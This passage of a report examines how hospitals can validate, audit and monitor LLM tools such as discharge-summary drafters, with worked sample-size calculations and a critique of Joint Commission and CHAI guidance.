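The meta-analysis gives an average, but whether review helps depends on the task. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work were better at removing fabrications than at improving diagnoses, and those in the NOHARM trial knew things that the AI missed. A hospital could therefore ask reviewers to look for invented facts and missing context, and to change a diagnosis only if they can give a reason. Loss of skill is a problem for both sides of the argument, because it would make physicians worse reviewers, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect, and would leave fewer people able to take over when the AI fails.

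*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution for a different reason, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement. That field distinguishes the process of care from its outcome, and the five cognitive tasks are all processes. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult improved the process without clearly improving outcomes.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, offer a standard both sides could accept. Physicians have professional autonomy because it serves patients, so it may justifiably give way where something else serves them better. On this view, the American Medical Association can't defend giving physicians the final say where that makes care worse. Emanuel and his co-authors, in turn, need evidence that patients do better, not just that models score higher.

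The other disagreement is about who is responsible for harm, and a more accurate model wouldn't settle it. The medical reference service epocrates points out that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a human is supervising. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel acknowledges that regulatory clearance, malpractice responsibility and payment are unsolved obstacles to large-scale use.

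Physician oversight gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but the physician doesn't have to review every case. In clinical laboratories, analysers can already release routine results that nobody has checked individually, and the laboratory's director is responsible for the system. A medical director could take the same responsibility for an AI that sends normal results or renews prescriptions. This would be harder, because an LLM's errors are less predictable than an analyser's and its maker may change the model without notice. A sensible director would want to know how often the AI fails and to be able to switch it off.

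## Validation, training and monitoring

A medical director who is responsible for an AI system needs to know how often it fails in their own hospital. The vendor's results from other sites are a weak guide, because the patients, record templates and workload may differ. The hospital therefore has to test the tool before it affects patients, train staff to use it and monitor it afterwards.

The main American guidance on these steps is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The Joint Commission is the country's main hospital accreditor, and CHAI's members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance covers principles but gives no sample sizes or pass marks, so each hospital has to choose its own.

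### Before the tool affects patients

A hospital that wants an LLM to draft discharge summaries for a physician to check and sign should first write down what the tool may do and for which patients. For example, the tool might summarise stays on the general medical wards but not in paediatrics, and list a patient's medicines but not propose new ones. The hospital should also define what counts as a serious error before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to decide later that a missing allergy was a minor error.

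CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centers in New York, includes a method for rating risk by criteria such as the consequences of failure, the vulnerability of the patients, the difficulty of monitoring the output and the time available to intervene. The criteria are sensible, but the one for human oversight is too lenient. It rates a use as low-risk if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, even if the reviewers miss most of the errors, as they did in Biro's simulation.

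The hospital then tests the tool on its own past records. Scott and colleagues argue that every generative AI tool needs local validation, even one that a regulator has approved. Clinicians could compare several hundred drafts with the full records of the stays they describe. They should run some cases more than once, because an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. The test should also include many complicated stays, such as those in which the patient changed wards twice.

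An average can hide a group of patients for whom the tool works badly. If the tool makes serious errors in 2 percent of the summaries for 900 English-speaking patients and 12 percent of those for 100 patients who speak other languages, the overall rate is only 3 percent. The estimate for the smaller group is also imprecise, since 12 errors in 100 summaries are compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 20 percent. The hospital should therefore include more patients from small groups than a random sample would contain.

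The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current cases but the clinicians treating those patients don't see its output. This can reveal problems that a test on old records misses, such as laboratory results that arrive after the tool has written its draft. Physicians still write their own summaries during the trial, so the hospital can also count the errors in those and compare them fairly with the tool's.

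A silent trial doesn't show how physicians will respond to the drafts. A chatbot that interviews patients can't be tested this way at all, because patients have to see its questions. The nearest substitute is to have a physician watch each conversation live, as in the Boston study of AMIE. After the silent trial, CHAI's sequence continues with a small pilot and then wider use, with audits to decide whether to keep, change or retire the tool.

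The hospital should decide in advance which results would allow the tool to move to the next step. It might require that serious errors occur in no more than 2 percent of drafts overall, no more often than in the physicians' own summaries, and in no more than 4 percent of drafts for any language group. It might also stop the trial if the tool ever leaves out a blood thinner. Utah set such a threshold for Legion Health's AI but not in its agreement with Doctronic.

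The threshold also has to allow for chance. If 400 silent drafts contain eight serious errors, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could be from about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. A cautious hospital would require the top of that range to fall below its limit, which would take a larger test or a better tool.

### Why agreement is not correctness

It is easier to ask whether a physician agrees with the AI than to establish whether the AI is right, but the two can differ a great deal. Suppose physicians correctly judge whether a patient needs an appointment within a week 90 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

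0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If a physician is right in 90 percent of cases, a perfect AI would agree with the physician in only 90 percent of cases. An AI that reproduced all of the physician's decisions, including the mistakes, would agree in 100 percent of cases but be right in 90 percent. Ranking the tools by agreement would put the worse one first, and requiring 95 percent agreement would exclude the perfect one.

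The physicians who rated Penda's visits agreed only modestly on which records contained an error, so any one physician's judgement would have been a poor standard. A hospital that uses physicians' judgements as the standard should have two physicians assess each case separately, before they see the AI's answer, and ask a third to settle disagreements. It should also report how often the first two agreed, since the AI's rate of agreement with physicians means little without that figure.

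Hospitals can count some errors without asking whether clinicians agree with the AI. For example, they can check the doses in discharge summaries against the pharmacy record. It is harder to establish whether a follow-up plan was sensible. Later events, such as an unplanned return to hospital, give some information, but they take time to appear and often have other causes.

### What clinicians should be able to do

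*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of AI skills. Everyone who uses AI needs the first. A smaller group of experienced users needs the second, which includes judging whether a diagnostic tool misses too many cases to be used for screening. Clinicians who govern AI need the third, and must be able to justify a change to a model and plan how to validate it.

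The proposal describes these skills as actions an assessor can observe. For example, a clinician at the first tier should find a fabricated dose in a draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory data and trusted guidelines. They should also refuse an AI agent's request for information it doesn't need, such as a patient's social history for a prescription refill. These actions are a better basis for a course than a lecture on how LLMs work, because the hospital can see whether staff have learned to do them.

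Staff using the discharge tool should know which errors it made in the local tests and where to look for them. If it often left out medication changes, they should compare the draft with the medication chart instead of just rereading the draft. They should also know how to report errors, including those they catch before signing.

A useful addition to the first tier would be for physicians to form their own view before reading the output. A physician could take half a minute to note what the next doctor must know, then open the draft. This would help most in catching omissions, because the physician could compare the draft with those notes.

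It is less clear whether training makes clinicians better at finding errors. Cao and colleagues leave that question to future trials and acknowledge that good skills assessment results don't guarantee better patient outcomes. Qazi's trial of physicians trained in AI couldn't test whether training improves error-finding either, because it had no untrained comparison group.

A hospital could test its own training course by giving staff drafts that contain known errors about fictional patients, once before the course and once after it. Other staff would take both tests before their own training, and their results would show how much people improve just by taking the test twice. CHAI recommends tracking who has completed training, but this only measures attendance and doesn't show whether staff can find an error such as a wrong dose.

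Staff also need to practise without the AI. If the hospital switches off a faulty tool, physicians have to write the summaries themselves, and they may have lost some of their skill at it. Cao and colleagues suggest adding "automation-off" scenarios to simulation training and to the hospital's plans for computer failures.

### What to measure once the tool is in use

Once physicians are signing the drafts, the easiest measure to track is how often they change them. Scott and colleagues suggest monitoring individual clinicians, such as those who never edit a discharge summary. Someone who has signed hundreds of drafts without changing any is probably not reading them closely. Across a hospital, a falling edit rate could mean either that the drafts are improving or that physicians are checking them less carefully.

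| | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Drafts corrected | Errors left per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 60% | 6% | 40 |
| Later, if the drafts improve | 5% | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Later, if physicians read less carefully | 10% | 30% | 3% | 70 |

In this invented example, the share of corrected drafts halves in both later scenarios, but the number of remaining errors halves in one and nearly doubles in the other. Stylistic edits make the edit rate even harder to interpret. Override rates, which measure how often clinicians reject an AI's advice or dismiss its alerts, have the same problem.

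An auditor can separate the two explanations by comparing both the draft and the signed version with the record. If 400 drafts contain 20 errors and the signed versions still contain 14 of them, the physicians caught six, or 30 percent. The errors in the drafts are a measure of the tool's accuracy, and those left in the signed versions are the ones that reached the next doctor.

Scott and colleagues also mention inserting faulty outputs at random to see whether users notice them, but warn of ethical and practical problems. A physician could sign a planted error and another doctor could act on it. To prevent this, the software would have to remove any planted error as soon as the physician signed. Testing with fictional patients is safer.

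Incident reports cover failures that an auditor might never think to look for. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals treat AI errors like other patient safety events, record them in their existing system, and report them confidentially to an independent organisation so that others can learn from them. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common errors are, because a rise may only mean that staff have become more willing to report.

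### How many outputs to audit

Suppose 2 percent of drafts normally contain a serious error and the hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles to 4 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any month when nothing has changed. It also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling in a single month's audit, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a random sample, the usual approximation gives

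*n* = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 391.

The two square roots reflect how much the number of errors varies by chance at each rate. The numbers in front of them are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The denominator is the square of the change the hospital wants to detect, so detecting a change half as large requires roughly four times as many drafts.

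Because errors come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample. The hospital should audit about 425 drafts a month and raise the alarm if 14 or more contain a serious error. It would expect between eight and nine at the normal rate and 17 at the doubled rate of 4 percent. If the rate stays at 4 percent, there is about a 4 percent chance that two monthly audits in a row will not raise the alarm.

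At three minutes per draft, the audit takes about 21 hours a month. Other changes need very different samples.

| Change in the error rate | Approximate number of outputs to audit each month |
|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 120 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 |

These numbers assume that the auditors find every serious error. If they find only half, the apparent rate rises from 1 to 2 percent instead of from 2 to 4, and the hospital needs about 790 drafts. If they find only a third, it needs about 1,200. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the normal rate, which it can estimate only roughly from a few hundred silent drafts.

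Rare errors need a different kind of check, such as a simple program that compares every medication list with the pharmacy record. This would cost far less than having a clinician read 8,000 summaries.

### When the model changes

Scott and colleagues warn that a vendor may update a generative AI tool without telling its users. A hospital's contract should require advance notice of changes and, if possible, the right to return to the previous version. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendors be able to directly contact whoever monitors the tool, because an update may require an unplanned check.

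For that check, the hospital can keep a fixed set of cases and rerun them after each update. It should also rerun them at regular intervals, in case an update was unannounced, and after any change to the prompt, since one such change in the Asgari study increased fabrications sixfold.

The hospital should compare the two versions case by case, because the new one can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. For example, if serious errors fall from ten to eight in 300 cases, the new version may have fixed nine old errors and introduced seven new ones. If most of those seven are omitted allergies, the hospital should refuse the update. It should also add new cases from time to time, because a vendor that knows the old ones may improve the tool only on those.

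A tool can also get worse because the hospital changes something. Cao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a discharge summary tool whose accuracy falls below its 95 percent threshold after the hospital alters its note template. The director restores the previous version of the model while the technical team repairs the new one. But the older version will receive the new template too, so this would work only if it handles that template better. The hospital would have to test this first or restore the old template. If it can do neither, it is safer to switch the tool off and have clinicians write the summaries, which is the response the example gives for software that can't return to an earlier version.

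The hospital needs a rule, written in advance, for returning to closer review. After an alarm, a tool with full autonomy could go back to needing approval before its output is released, much as happens after a severe adverse event in Nolla Health's acne pilot. Drafts that a physician already signs need a different response, such as having a second clinician check each one against the record. The rule should name someone who can switch the tool off at any time, including nights and weekends. The tool should pass its original tests again before the hospital relaxes the review.

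### What the guidance asks of hospitals

The September 2025 guidance includes many of these steps, but mostly in general terms.

| Step | Joint Commission and CHAI's recommendation | What the hospital has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ask the vendor how it tested the tool and check that it suits local patients | Sample size, pass mark and silent trial |
| Training | Teach staff about the specific tool and their role | A test of whether they can find errors |
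| Monitoring | Check tools more often if they influence clinical decisions | Number of outputs to audit |
| Updates | Make sure the vendor informs whoever monitors the tool | A fixed set of cases to run again |
| Incidents | Report them internally and, in confidence, to an independent body | A rule for returning to closer review |

The Joint Commission and CHAI say that hospitals can check tools for administrative or documentation tasks "periodically" but need to check those that inform or drive clinical decisions more often. A hospital that classified discharge summaries as documentation might therefore audit them too rarely. The rest of the monitoring advice is reasonable.

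Two follow-ups appeared in 2026. In May, CHAI (2026) released playbooks it had developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations. They cover eight topics, including risk assessment, third-party management and training. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It certifies that a hospital has suitable governance, monitoring and education but doesn't certify any AI product, so a certified hospital could still be using an inaccurate scribe.

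The Joint Commission kept the certification flexible for the sake of small hospitals. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that it had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but that in some hospitals the chief operating officer also does maintenance work. Limited staffing is a good reason not to require seven specialists, but a weaker reason to leave out numbers, because small hospitals are less able than large ones to work out how many drafts to audit.

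The guidance also doesn't specify who should do the work. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that in the United States it is unclear who is responsible for validating models and who pays when something goes wrong. A vendor can test its tool once for all its customers, but it has an interest in the result and doesn't have every hospital's records.

Many hospitals may have adopted AI before setting up a way to oversee it. According to CHAI's slides, 72 percent of health systems are using or piloting AI tools, but fewer than 30 percent have a formal framework for governing them. The slides give no source for these figures, and the share with a framework isn't a measure of how many test their tools on local patients.

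### Practices without data staff

A practice with two doctors can't audit 425 drafts a month. If it audits 50 and raises the alarm at four serious errors, it has only a 14 percent chance of noticing in a given month that the rate of such errors has doubled from 2 to 4 percent. A lower threshold would detect more real changes but cause more false alarms. Nine such practices that use the same tool could pool their audits to reach 450 drafts a month, if they agree on what counts as a serious error.

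Sharing the work is probably the best option for testing too. Scott and colleagues suggest that specialised units could validate and pilot tools for affiliated services, and prefer central evaluation for widely used or high-risk tools. Each practice would then need only a smaller local check. CHAI also recommends that health centers explore shared services with their peers, but advises them to first list the AI tools they already use and name someone responsible for the policy.

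The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language and questions that a practice can ask vendors. The most useful questions for a small practice are probably how often the tool made serious errors, which patients were affected, and how the vendor will announce changes. The vendor may also offer to monitor the tool, which is better than no monitoring, but the practice should still check some outputs itself.

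Before using an AI scribe or drafting tool, doctors could check 20 outputs from their own patients against the source. Even if all 20 are sound, the true error rate could still be about one in seven, so this check can expose a bad tool but can't show that one is safe. A practice with no better evidence should keep requiring a clinician to approve outputs before release and avoid tools that act alone.
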